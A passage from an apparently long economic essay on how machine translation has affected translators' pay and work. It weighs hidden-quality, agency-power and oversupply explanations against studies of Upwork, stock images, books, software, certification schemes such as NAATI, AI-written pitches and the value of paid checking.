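Peng told the audience not to be too pessimistic, because the output figure leaves out technology companies that now sell AI translation. He may be right about the industry as a whole, but money that moves from agencies to software companies no longer pays for translators' work. He said almost 30% of Chinese companies' translation tasks are now done with no human involvement, and about 40% are done by machine translation with post-editing.

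Translation prices in China have dropped sharply, if four translators' accounts are typical. *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu about young translators, reports that written translation has gone from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 yuan or less. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because the higher price was for top-end work in 2017 and the lower one is a general rate. But the article also describes agencies cutting their rates repeatedly since 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan at a time, and offers of 30 or 40 yuan for the simplest jobs.

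One of the four, Anna, owns a small agency whose income halved in 2020. The pandemic had stopped conferences, and AI had little effect. She has since specialised in medical work, and the agency's income has recovered to 600,000–700,000 yuan a year, close to what it was before. Her top day rate for interpreting is now 8,000 yuan, up from 3,500 in 2017.

None of these figures can settle how much of the work went because clients could not judge quality.

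## Whether hidden quality explains the decline

Writers on translation blamed hidden quality for translators' low pay long before machines could translate well. Chan (2005), in *Why are most translators underpaid?*, started from the common view that translators earn little because the public thinks little of their work, and that many good translators therefore leave for other jobs. Chan found this view reasonable but thought it relied too heavily on value judgements to test, and explained low pay by asymmetric information instead.

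In 2018 the ATA Chronicle, the magazine of the American Translators Association, made a similar argument using Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. It quoted Luigi Muzii, who predicted that growing demand and the departure of good translators "will lead inexorably to a chronic shortfall of qualified language specialists". In January 2026, Palmer warned of a market for lemons. Agencies told her that clients often mistake expert advice for self-interest and then choose by price.

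This explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports it. Chan's argument is theoretical, and Palmer heard mainly from sellers. The Chronicle relied on surveys by the research firm Common Sense Advisory, in which more agencies reported trouble finding qualified linguists between 2006 and 2012. Good translators leaving the profession would produce that result, but so would demand growing faster than universities could train people.

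The timing also counts against the theory, because clients were no better at judging translations in 2005 than they are now. Their ignorance may explain why translators have long earned modest pay, but it can't explain why growth in American translator jobs slowed around 2010 or why freelance work dropped after ChatGPT's release. Both changes coincided with improvements in software. If hidden quality matters, it is because the new software took more of the market than it would have if clients could judge quality.

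### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that machine translation became good enough for many texts, so clients who understood the difference stopped paying people to translate them.

Agencies may also have used their bargaining power. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. If, for example, the agency charged the broadcaster $9 a minute before the switch and $5.50 after it, it still keeps $4 and the broadcaster gets the whole saving. If it still charges $9, it keeps $7.50. The newspaper does not report what the agency's clients paid, so we cannot tell from Čermoch's pay cut who gained from it.

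Agencies can also shift costs to translators without lowering the headline rate. Palmer reports that some pay post-editors only for the passages they change. A translator who checks 100 machine-translated sentences against the original and corrects ten gets paid for only ten.

Freelancers are probably in a weak position to resist lower rates. Lambert and Walker, in *Because We're Worth It*, describe rate-setting as a problem for both new and established translators. But agencies in the 2025 European survey expected their own business to shrink, which would be surprising if agencies in general were keeping the savings. The large international agencies were suffering less, so bargaining power may matter most in their case.

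The remaining possibility is that there are too many translators. Almost anyone with two languages and an internet connection can bid for work, which pushes rates down even without machine translation. The Common Sense Advisory surveys are evidence against this for the years before 2012, because agencies would not have struggled to find good translators if there had been too many of them. Oversupply also does not explain why workloads have shrunk along with rates since 2022, unless the number of translators has grown very quickly.

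Each explanation has different consequences for skilled translators and for the clients who can judge their work.

| | Hidden quality | Good-enough machines | Agency power | Oversupply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra demand for skilled people | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks if agencies pay everyone one rate | Holds or grows |
| Who leaves first | The best | The weaker ones | Those with other options, often the best | Those who earn least |
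| Quality of delivered work | Falls | Stays adequate for its purpose | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Buyers who can judge quality | Keep paying for skill | Switch to machines | Keep paying, but translators get less | Keep hiring people, at lower rates |

Hidden quality and agency power look similar in this table because both drive out people who can earn more elsewhere. Separating them would take records of what clients paid and what translators received for the same jobs. Hidden quality is easier to distinguish from good machines, because we can look at what buyers do when they can judge quality.

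### Price and skill on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied whether clients on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, still choose people for their skill. In March 2026 they collected 201,857 worker profiles and kept the 49,610 workers who had listed a field of work and started at least one contract in 2022. They then counted each worker's new contracts in every quarter from the start of 2021 to early 2026. The total was 2.26 million contracts, though just over half of the quarterly counts were zero.

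A worker's profile shows clients her description of herself, her credentials, her reputation on the site and her hourly rate. Siddiq and Zhang describe the first three as signals of "human capital", meaning education, experience and skill. They used software to turn the written parts into numbers that reflect their meaning, and fitted a model that uses all four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a worker will win.

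To find out how much each kind of information mattered, they used Shapley values, a way of dividing a result fairly among the things that produced it. For example, the model might predict 2 contracts for the average worker. For one translator, it might predict 3 from her reputation alone, 2.4 from her price alone and 3.2 from both. Adding reputation first raises the prediction by 1, and adding it after price raises it by 0.8, so reputation contributes the average, 0.9. By the same method, price contributes 0.3. Together they account for the 1.2 contracts separating her prediction from the average worker's. With four kinds of information, the calculation takes 16 versions of the model, one for each possible combination.

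Siddiq and Zhang then compared fields by their exposure to language models. They used an existing score for the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up at least twofold without lowering quality. Translation scores 0.8, the highest in the data, while legal work scores 0.15 and audio production zero. The table shows how much more each outcome changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed field than in an unexposed one.

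| | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per worker | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of workers with strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced workers over cheaper ones | −3.2% | −7.9% |

Self-description, credentials and reputation each lost roughly the same amount. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is turning labour into a commodity. If clients think software evens out the quality of freelancers' work, they have less reason to consider degrees and ratings and more reason to compare rates.

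The −7.8% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The model can identify translators from their profile text. If ChatGPT had taken the same share of work from every translator, good or bad, the words that identify translators would predict fewer contracts, and the contribution of profile information would fall anyway. The contribution of price could rise just because workers in exposed fields charge less and clients across the site were turning to cheaper workers.

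The last two rows avoid most of this problem because they compare workers with one another. Siddiq and Zhang split workers into halves by how much their profiles had raised their predicted demand before ChatGPT, and separately by hourly rate. In both splits, the top half's lead narrowed more in exposed fields, although the −3.2% estimate for hourly rate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

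They also checked how easily chance could produce such results by shuffling the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times. For the whole period, about 35% of the shuffles produced a change in the skill lead at least as large as the real one, and about 41% did so for price. For the last four quarters, the figures were about 17% and 12%. Only 0.5% of shuffles matched both late changes, which is stronger evidence against chance, though two results together are always rarer than either alone.

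The estimates for translation are also partly an extrapolation, because they come from a straight line fitted across all fields and translation is at the far end. The median worker's field has a score of only 0.219.

There is weak evidence that skill has lost its premium among translators, though the evidence grew stronger over time. Among salaried American translators and interpreters, however, the best-paid tenth have had slightly larger raises since 2023 than the worst-paid tenth.

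Even a clear fall in the premium for degrees and ratings would have two possible explanations. Clients may have stopped caring about these credentials because the machine now does the job well whoever operates it, or because they wrongly believe that it does. Upwork's records cover contracts but not translation quality, so they can't be used to tell whether clients are right. The records do fit poorly with hidden substitution, where workers disguise machine output as their own work. Clients who feared this would probably look harder at ratings and work history, which new impostors lack, and workers who had them would have extended their lead.

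### Who leaves first

Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that people with less skill and experience are taking their place. A rate cut can cause this even if the agency doesn't intend it. Suppose the agency pays 4 cents a word. A translator who checks every sentence against the original covers 500 words an hour and earns $20. One who skims the draft for awkward phrases covers 2,000 and earns $80, so the skimmer stays while the careful translator looks for other work.

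Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, called thorough checking "two or three times harder than pure translation work", for half the pay.

An agency could often tell careful editors from careless ones by measuring how much they changed and how long the job took. If it can't, it faces adverse selection among its own freelancers. Even if it can, it may not bother, because its client won't notice the difference. In that case, the client's inability to judge quality still causes the problem.

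Interviews are good evidence that something happens and of how the people involved understand it, but they can't establish how common it is. Translators with different languages and specialities described similar cuts and similar reasons for refusing, so this is unlikely to be one person's grievance. However, they were judging their own skill against that of their replacements, and nobody tested either group. The journalist had also met them while researching a book about people on the front lines of technological change, and a translator content with post-editing would have been a less obvious subject for it.

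Refusing post-editing also doesn't mean leaving the profession. A translator with a good reputation may drop the agency and work for law firms that still pay her old rate. Her leaving would lower the quality of the agency's work without reducing the number of good translators.

Surveys give more evidence about how many translators may leave but less about how skilled they are. The Australian government surveyed more than 2,000 translators and interpreters, and nearly a third of those who answered the question said they were likely to leave the sector. In *Why interpreters and translators say they are likely to leave the sector*, Macreadie and Pym point out that 40% of the sample skipped that question and 70 people gave retirement as their reason. Excluding those 70, they calculate that 16.3% of the whole sample were likely to leave. That assumes everyone who skipped the question plans to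 stay, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork data covered only workers whose profiles still existed in March 2026, so they could not tell whether the best had already closed their accounts. They cite a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that the top workers in writing-related jobs lost more demand than others after ChatGPT. That gave top workers a reason to leave, but it doesn't show that they left. The evidence that the best translators leave first is weak, because it consists mostly of translators' own reports and none of it tracks people of known ability over time.

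### Delivered quality and informed clients

If bad translations are driving out good ones because clients can't tell them apart, the average translation clients receive should be getting worse. There is no evidence on whether it is. The yearly contests show the quality that professionals and machine developers can achieve when they know judges will score the work, but an agency's clients get whatever the agency sends. A proper test would be to order similar translations from the same agencies every few years, without saying why, and have bilingual judges score them blind.

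The Financial Times also heard that more companies are dropping human checking because raw machine translation increasingly satisfies them. The machines could now be good enough, but it could equally be that the companies can't see the errors. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of quality unless someone on their staff can read the translations.

Clients who can judge quality are therefore a useful test of this explanation. European Union institutions employ many linguists, yet they too have moved work to AI tools. *AI Translation Tools Disrupt Human Translators' Livelihoods as Work Dries Up*, a summary by myk-e, quotes the translator Timothy McKeon, who lost 70% of his income when his EU work dried up. Canada's Translation Bureau, which must know more about translation quality than almost any other employer in the country, plans to cut a quarter of its staff.

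Both cases count against hidden quality as the main explanation, although the evidence is weak. A public body may cut translation to save money even when its linguists object, and the managers who set the budget may not be able to judge the work. Stronger evidence would come from comparing companies that have a native speaker of the target language on staff with similar companies that don't. If hidden quality mattered a great deal, the companies with a native speaker would still be paying for translators, while the others would have switched to machines.

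### Images, books and software

Other markets offer a rougher test, because their buyers can see more of what they are getting.

In *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), Goldberg presented newer estimates for the stock image site that requires labels on AI images. They show a larger increase in images than the 2025 version did. The number of images produced rose by 136% and total sales by 82%. Sales of non-AI images fell by 28%, and the number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29%. Quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among non-AI images.

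Between versions, the estimated rise in active artists went from 88% to 47%, and the estimated rise in overall quality from 2% to 10%. Both are still increases, which suggests that the weaker artists left, the opposite of what happens in a lemons market. Human artists lost a large part of their business to a labelled product that buyers could inspect before choosing.

The artists' losses also depended on what they drew or photographed. Goldberg and Lam found in the 2025 version that many more non-AI artists left categories without people than categories with them. An image of a recognisable person needs that person's legal release, which is harder to supply for a software-generated face.

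Books are closer to translation, because a reader can sample only a few pages before buying and sellers rarely admit to using AI. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. NBER, the US research organisation that issued the study, reports in its summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 to over 300,000.

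Books containing AI text made up more than half of the 2025 releases. They had fewer readers and lower ratings, which lowered the average. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) quotes a May 2026 version of the study, in which the number and quality of human-written books stayed stable.

A fall in average quality is weak evidence of a lemons market on its own. Suppose a shop sells ten good books and then adds twenty poor ones. The average drops, but a reader who can find the good ones has lost nothing. According to the NBER summary, the 200th-best new book in a category each month improved, while the top 100 showed no clear change.

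The estimated gain to readers has shrunk with each revision. The first version of Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) estimated that language models could raise the value readers get from new books, beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. The summary in May gave 5% to 10%, and the latest abstract describes the gain from AI books only as modest. Readers still seem to have gained slightly, whereas buyers in a lemons market lose.

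Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software over the full text of 14,419 novels and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Nearly all the novels were self-published, and none disclosed using AI. Books whose text was more than a quarter AI-generated made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11.3% of the revenue. Those with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and earned 72.5% of the revenue.

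On average, a human-written novel earned about twice as much as one with a lot of AI text, although no label told readers which was which. If readers had been completely unable to judge quality, the two kinds would have earned about the same. Part of the gap probably comes from authors who already had a following, since Reimers and Waldfogel find that differences between authors explain most of the gap in readership. But readers come to follow authors by reading their work, and a one-time translation buyer has no comparable experience to draw on.

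In seven of eight genres, human-written novels released in 2025 still earned less per book in roughly their first three months on sale than those released in 2023. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution, because many more books share a pool of spending that grew more slowly. They also report that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, but that comparison exaggerates the dilution. The comparison of launches is fairer because their sample starts with books published in January 2023, so every book that sold in the first quarter was new, while by 2026 many were older titles that were probably selling fewer copies than at launch.

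Software is the clearest contrast with translation because it is usually obvious when a program doesn't work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

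The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Senior engineers increased their output at least as much as junior ones after taking up AI, and the difference between levels was not statistically significant. The Financial Times, comparing the two trades, similarly concludes that experienced programmers have so far gained from AI, while experienced translators are losing out to less skilled people.

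Reversals reveal only the faults that somebody notices, though, and the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% during the study. Reversals also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually well placed too, because it set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. Still, its experience shows that a buyer with many experts can adopt AI on a huge scale, so mass adoption doesn't show that buyers are being fooled.

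Software also differs from translation in ways unrelated to how visible quality is. A company can nearly always think of another feature to build, but the firm in Leeds needs its manual in Turkish only once per edition. The Financial Times also suggests that programmers still solve the problems while AI does the typing, whereas in translation AI solves the problems and people check the result. Either difference could explain why programmers are doing better than translators, even if clients could judge translations perfectly.

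### How much the theory accounts for

No study measures how much of translators' lost work came from clients who would have chosen differently if they could judge quality. The stock image site is a rough benchmark, because its buyers saw every picture and every AI label, yet sales of non-AI images fell by 28%. After ChatGPT's release, translators on one freelance platform lost 29.7% of their translation earnings relative to a comparison group. The two markets are so different that the similarity of these figures is a coincidence, but human producers can evidently lose this much business even when quality is not hidden.

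Machine translation that is good enough for buyers' needs probably explains most of the decline in translation work, and the agencies' bargaining power may have made rates fall further. Buyers' inability to judge quality most likely accounts for a minority of the lost orders, and the data don't support a more exact figure. Within that minority, clients who undervalue the quality of human work are probably more common than clients who receive AI output without knowing it, since many clients now ask for AI themselves.

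The theory is most convincing where clients rarely check the translation and either machines still handle the text badly, as with subtitles, or one mistake can be expensive, as with contracts and safety instructions. Such texts may be a small part of the market but account for much of the harm. In the earlier examples, choosing the machine by mistake cost the Leeds firm £15 on a warranty leaflet and £925 on the mixer's safety warnings.

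## Certificates, reputation and other signals of quality

A careful translator would gain a lot by proving that she is good. The firm in Leeds would pay her £100 for a warranty leaflet if it could tell her from a seller of disguised machine output. The firm can't read the translation, so she has to offer other evidence, such as a certificate, a degree or the names of satisfied clients. Economists call such evidence a signal, meaning something that buyers can observe and good sellers can supply more easily than bad ones.

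### What makes a signal believable

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains when a signal of quality can be trusted. An employer cannot see how able applicants are but can see how long they studied. If able people find studying easier, they may stay in education longer than less able people would think worthwhile for the higher wage. The employer can then take a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

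Suppose clients pay £110 for a leaflet translated by a certified translator and £20 for one from anybody else, because they assume the uncertified work is done by machine. A certificate lasts for 100 leaflets. Each leaflet costs a skilled translator £80 to produce, so she makes £30 on each with a certificate and turns the jobs down without one. The certificate is therefore worth £3,000 to her. Someone selling machine translations spends £5 a leaflet and makes £15 on each without a certificate and £105 with one, so the certificate is worth £9,000 to him.

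The certificate works if the skilled translator can get it for less than £3,000 and the unskilled one cannot get it for less than £9,000. If the exam costs her £1,000 in fees and preparation, and would cost him £12,000 because he would have to learn Turkish first, she will take it and he won't. It is not enough for the exam to cost him more than it costs her. If he could pass for £5,000, he would pay five times as much as she did and still profit, and clients would soon stop paying £110 for certified work.

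Cheap machine output makes the condition harder to meet because it raises the value of a certificate to an impostor. When he had to spend £50 to produce something that looked like Turkish, the same certificate was worth only £6,000 to him. An exam that cost him £7,000 would have kept him out then, but would not now.

A certificate also shows only that its holder can translate, not that she translated this leaflet. She can still paste the text into a free tool and make £105 instead of £30. Certification can keep out unskilled translators, but it does little to stop skilled ones from leaving the work to a tool.

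### Certificates for sale

Some certificates are poor signals of quality because anybody can buy one. In *The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union*, a study for the European Commission, Pym, Grin and colleagues (2012) describe a Global Translation Institute that sold the title of Certified Translation Professional for US$227 per language pair. Candidates read material that was not specific to any language and took an online exam. The programme covered 22 language pairs but presented its trainers as experts in only five. An association founded in Buenos Aires in 2009 offered a logo, an email address and a directory entry for US$60 a year to anyone with four years' experience. The machine seller in the example above would earn back either fee by selling three leaflets at most.

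The Commission study drew on earlier surveys and about 100 experts and informants, and concluded that most traditional signals were failing. The EU countries had 103 associations of translators and interpreters. Romania had authorised far more translators than the market was likely to need. Employers tended to trust experience or their own tests over degrees and memberships. Members of the main French association did earn more than non-members, but successful translators may be more likely to join.

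Janet Fraser (2016), a freelance translator and trainer, reviewed the book version. She admired the survey work but judged the central argument "not adequately substantiated". She found no evidence in the book that mistrust was reinforcing itself or that translators were leaving in large numbers. She also doubted some of the arithmetic. The researchers had guessed the number of British translators and interpreters from the country's share of the world market, which implied that 76.7% of them belonged to an association. A signal works only if buyers respond to it, but the study left out the views of agencies and companies that buy translations, which Fraser considered a major omission.

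Official documents are an exception to the general disorder. In some European countries a state body tests and authorises sworn translators, in others the right degree is enough, and elsewhere a notary certifies the translation or nobody does. Someone who needs a birth certificate translated for a visa doesn't have to judge the translator if the office accepts only authorised ones. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents in Spain, told Understanding AI that some of her work goes to courts. The resulting article, *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, describes a robust market for human translation of such documents, because errors can be expensive. But a rule requiring authorised translators brings them work even when a machine would have done the job well, so the demand is only partly evidence that clients value quality.

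### What buyers make of the evidence

Andy Chan argued in 2005 that translators' pay was low because buyers could not see quality. In *Effectiveness of translator certification as a signaling device* (2009), Chan had eight people who recruited translators in Hong Kong rank fictitious résumés and explain their choices. Degrees and relevant experience mattered most. Most of the recruiters regarded certification as an "add-on" and preferred a degree, partly because they knew little about how certification worked or misunderstood it.

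Eight interviews in one city cannot show what buyers in general think. Still, recruiters hire translators for a living and presumably know more about certificates than a maker of dough mixers does. A certificate is no use to a skilled translator if her clients think the exam costs $227, even though it would cost an impostor £12,000.

Online marketplaces have created their own signals of quality. In a 2016 article, Pym and colleagues traced the history of ProZ.com, which opened in 1999. Bidding at first drove down prices, and trustworthy translators left. By 2014 the site claimed 687,530 registered users. The researchers thought the whole world needed about half that many full-time professional translators and interpreters. ProZ.com had meanwhile added identity checks, client feedback and an accreditation scheme.

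Its directory always ranked paying members above non-paying ones. This helps clients little because the fee is the same for a good translator and a bad one, so it doesn't meet Spence's condition. The site also awarded points for answering colleagues' terminology questions, which is a better signal because an expert can answer in a minute what might take a novice an hour. Language models can now answer many of these questions, so the points have probably become easier to earn without skill.

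A past client's reference is evidence of a translation's quality only if the client could read the translation. A Turkish distributor who read the translator's last manual can vouch for it, but a British exporter who couldn't read it can vouch only for her punctuality and manners. Impostors who steal a real translator's CV can also claim her clients as their own. A firm can guard against this by phoning one of the clients on a number it finds itself, which takes a few minutes and requires nothing from an honest translator.

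A translator has more reason to stay honest with a client who is likely to keep hiring her. Suppose she expects another 100 leaflets from a client at a profit of £30 each. Pasting one leaflet into a free tool would earn her an extra £75, but if the client found out and dropped her, she would lose £3,000. She therefore has a reason to stay honest if the client would catch at least one substitution in 40. When only ten leaflets remain, the client would have to catch one in four. A one-time buyer gets almost no protection of this kind.

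### The Australian case

Australia has put more effort into certifying translators than most countries. NAATI, the National Accreditation Authority for Translators and Interpreters, dates from the 1970s, and the country's nine governments own it, according to the Queensland Government's *Statement of Endorsement of NAATI's certification system*. Its certificates expire after three years unless renewed. The Victorian Government's *NAATI certification system for translators* explains that candidates must meet minimum standards in several areas of competence, and that Certified Advanced Translators handle complex and technical material. Because governments are also the largest buyers of language services, the biggest customers understand the certificate far better than Chan's recruiters did.

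Many Australian practitioners told the federal government that they were likely to leave the sector, although a strong certificate ought to keep good translators if weak signals drive them away. Macreadie and Pym calculated the share likely to leave as 16.3%. It would be about 27% if the people who skipped the question felt the same as those who answered it.

Macreadie and Pym note that 16.3% is within the usual range for nurses and teachers, so it may reflect ordinary discontent with pay and conditions. The people most likely to leave were in their forties and had 5 to 15 years' experience. They more often worked in Chinese, the most widely spoken language after English, than in rarer languages where work is irregular. Their main reasons were low pay, insecure work, poor career prospects and lack of respect. Some practitioners also complained about agencies undercutting prices and scammers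 with fake NAATI credentials. The survey didn't ask about other jobs, so some of those planning to leave may only have meant to translate less.

Pym and colleagues then used survey data and interviews with 35 people involved in the market to ask why certification had not stabilised it. The journal version appears to be *Translator employment and the risk of market collapse* (Pym and Macreadie, *Translation & Interpreting*, 2026). The researchers considered whether NAATI had certified too many people, pay had always been low, or deceptive sellers had made certificates less trustworthy. They also considered public distrust of professionals, regardless of the quality of their work, and competition from uncertified members of the communities concerned. They concluded that these pressures may combine to push the market down and that no certification system could counter them all.

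The idea of too many certificates fits the Chinese figures. An exam with a pass mark shows a buyer that a translator is above a certain standard but not how far above. If 300 certified translators compete for work that would employ only 200, and buyers treat them all alike, the cheapest ones get the work. The best of the 300 are then in much the same position as good translators in a market without certificates. NAATI's higher grades could distinguish the best translators, but only if buyers ask for the higher grade and pay more for it.

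Certification may have slowed the decline, so none of this shows that it failed. Nobody knows how many translators would have left without it, and there is no similar country without a strong certificate to compare with.

The *Interim Report LSP Endorsement Model Measures* (2025) proposes extending NAATI's system to agencies by endorsing language service providers. This would give clients a signal of quality for the company they deal with, which matters because a translator's own certificate can't stop an agency from paying her so little that she has to rush. Governments could enforce the scheme by buying only from endorsed agencies.

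### When software writes the pitch

Clients often first meet a freelancer through an email or a bid, and a well-written one used to be a signal in Spence's sense. A translator who knew about dough mixers could quickly write a paragraph showing that she understood the manual, while someone bidding on every job would paste in standard text.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written proposals as a signal of quality on Freelancer.com, where workers send clients a proposal and a price. Their data, as Stafford recounts in *When trusted signals collapse*, covered 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications between 2021 and 2024, for jobs worth $30 to $250. They scored each proposal for signs of effort, such as whether the worker had understood the task and answered the client's questions. Before language models, workers with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to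 win the job. After ChatGPT was released and the site added its own writing tool in April 2023, the average proposal doubled in length and scored higher, but the score no longer predicted who won.

Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the market before AI, then used it to simulate a market in which proposals give buyers no information about workers' ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, the least able fifth won 14% more, and wages fell by 5%. Nobody had tested the workers' skills, so the researchers inferred ability from the effort workers put into proposals and the prices they asked.

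AI does not necessarily make a signal worse. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, her expertise, the boost she gets from AI, and chance. The reader sees only the total and tries to infer her expertise from it. In the basic model, everyone has the same incentive to make an effort, so AI's effect on the signal depends on how the boost varies with expertise.

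In one of their illustrations, expertise and chance each have a variance of 1, and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, expertise accounts for half the variation in pitches, 1/(1 + 1), so a reader who uses the pitch sensibly can remove half of her uncertainty about the writer's expertise. With AI, the share removed is (1 + c)²/(4 + 2c), where c is the covariance between expertise and the boost, a measure of how far the two rise together. If they are unrelated, c is 0 and the pitch removes only a quarter of the uncertainty. If experts gain much more from AI than novices do and c is 1, it removes two-thirds. The pitch is as informative as it was before AI when c is about 0.62, which is a correlation of about 0.44.

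Cowgill and colleagues then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and had employers and investors assess them. The researchers knew each writer's real experience, so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes. Access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by 4–9%, and evaluators asked for 6–9% more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks. ChatGPT seemed to help weaker candidates slightly more than strong ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

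Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, the effect was reversed. Experts gained more than novices, and evaluators made fewer mistakes. This could help a translator in Izmir who writes clumsy emails in English. The firm in Leeds is paying for her Turkish, and her English prose is poor evidence of how well she writes it. If she knows about machinery, ChatGPT can help her show that in English.

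If clients can no longer tell good workers from bad by their pitches, they can hire several people for small trial jobs, as Galdin and Silbert suggest. This makes sense for clients who can judge the results. The firm in Leeds couldn't use three test pages to choose a translator, because it couldn't read them.

### Refusing the machine

A skilled translator might also try to stand out by declining to use AI. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) tested a version of this idea with 300 people online. In each group, three experts competed for three clients over 25 rounds. One expert diagnosed the client's problem correctly 75% of the time, and the other two only 50%. Clients couldn't see which expert was more accurate, but they could recognise each expert and learned after every round whether their problem had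 been solved.

After ten rounds, experts in half the groups could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%. Renting it added 10 coins to the client's price. Clients could see who had rented it, and experts could ignore its advice. Experts in the other groups could spend the same amount to improve their own skill. Strong and weak experts were equally likely to pay for skill, but strong experts were much less likely than weak ones to rent the algorithm.

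Declining the algorithm meets Spence's condition. A client could expect to gain about 57 coins a round from an honest expert who used the algorithm well, and the same from an honest strong expert working alone, because the extra accuracy was worth about as much as the extra price. The expected gain from an honest weak expert working alone was only 40. Strong experts could therefore decline the algorithm without making their clients worse off, while weak experts who copied them would slowly reveal their weakness through their mistakes.

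In a second experiment, the strong experts who declined to rent the algorithm were mainly those who thought clients saw renting it as a sign of low ability. When the second phase lasted only one round, so nobody could build a reputation, strong and weak experts rented it equally often.

Translators who advertise that they never use AI may have the same motive as these strong experts. But their clients cannot see whether they keep the promise, and seldom learn whether the translation worked, so a bad translator can make the same claim for years. Refusing AI also harms clients more as machines improve, because a translator who refuses a tool that would catch her mistakes gives them worse work.

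### "Human-translated" labels

A label such as "human-translated" would turn the promise into a formal claim that somebody would have to check. The client cannot do this, because machines now write so fluently that the finished text reveals little about who or what translated it. An agency can look at the editing record, but if it profits from substituting machine output for human work, it has a reason to misreport what it finds. A marketplace such as ProZ.com checks translators' identities but doesn't check how they did a particular job.

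A professional association or a body like NAATI would be better placed. It could inspect the editing records of randomly chosen jobs and withdraw the certificate of anyone who had cheated. If a certificate is worth another £3,000 to a translator and she gains £75 a job by cheating, inspecting one job in 40 is enough to remove the financial incentive, provided the inspector always recognises a fake. The translator could retype a machine draft over a couple of hours to make the record look genuine, but this would use up some of the time she hoped to save.

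The inspectors would also need a definition of what the label allows. Most translators already use software that suggests phrases from earlier translations, and many start from a machine draft. A label that allows post-editing might cover a careless skim of machine output, while one that forbids any use of AI would rule out a translator who asks a chatbot about one technical term.

Under hidden substitution, a label that someone checks could restore the lost trade. In the earlier leaflet example, the firm lost £15 of value each time it ended up with a machine version because it couldn't identify a translator. A label is therefore worth having if the checks cost less than £15 a leaflet. With one inspection for every 40 leaflets, each inspection could cost up to £600. An unchecked label fails Spence's condition because an impostor can add it as easily as a real translator. False labels also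 most easily misled the Spanish translation students who knew least.

A "human-translated" label does little for a firm that undervalues quality, because the firm already knows that the cheap leaflet comes from a machine. The label could even lead the firm to overrate human work, since it describes how someone produced the text rather than how good it is. Professional translators often finished behind the best machines in the 2025 contest, so a client who trusts the label may pay £80 for a weak translation that is worse than the free version. An independent comparison of the two texts would help more, but the client would have to pay for it before knowing whether it was worth the fee.

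## When buyers will pay for checking

A client who cannot read a translation can pay someone to check it. A translation agency may have a second linguist review the text, or a post-editor may correct the machine's draft before the client receives it. Both are forms of verification, which is work done to find out whether an output is good enough to use. If clients paid for a lot of verification, machine translation would create work for skilled linguists as well as take it away.

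### What a check is worth

Suppose the firm in Leeds has a machine translation of its warranty leaflet and can pay a linguist £40 to check it. Let b be the chance that the leaflet contains a serious error, L the loss that error would cause, and d the chance that the linguist finds it. The firm can correct whatever she finds, so the check saves d × b × L on average. The check is worth buying when that saving exceeds its cost, k, which is £40 here.

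If one leaflet in five contains a serious error, each error costs £300 and the linguist finds 90% of them, a check saves an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 300, or £54, so it is worth paying £40 for. A firm that thinks only one leaflet in twenty has a serious error expects to save £13.50, so it skips the check and is on average £14 worse off per leaflet. It will seldom notice, because four leaflets in five have no serious error.

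The firm can read k off the quote and reasonably estimate L from its own business. It has little idea of b or d, and the obvious way to measure b is to buy the check. Demand for checking therefore depends on beliefs that most buyers cannot test.

A regular client can have a linguist check a sample of leaflets to get an idea of how often they contain errors. If one leaflet in five contains an error, there is a 14% chance that the linguist will find nothing in ten of them. If one in twenty does, the chance is 63%. Ten checks cost £400, which is reasonable for a firm that orders 200 leaflets a year but not for a firm that orders one. The result also goes out of date when the agency changes its software, and the client may not hear about the change.

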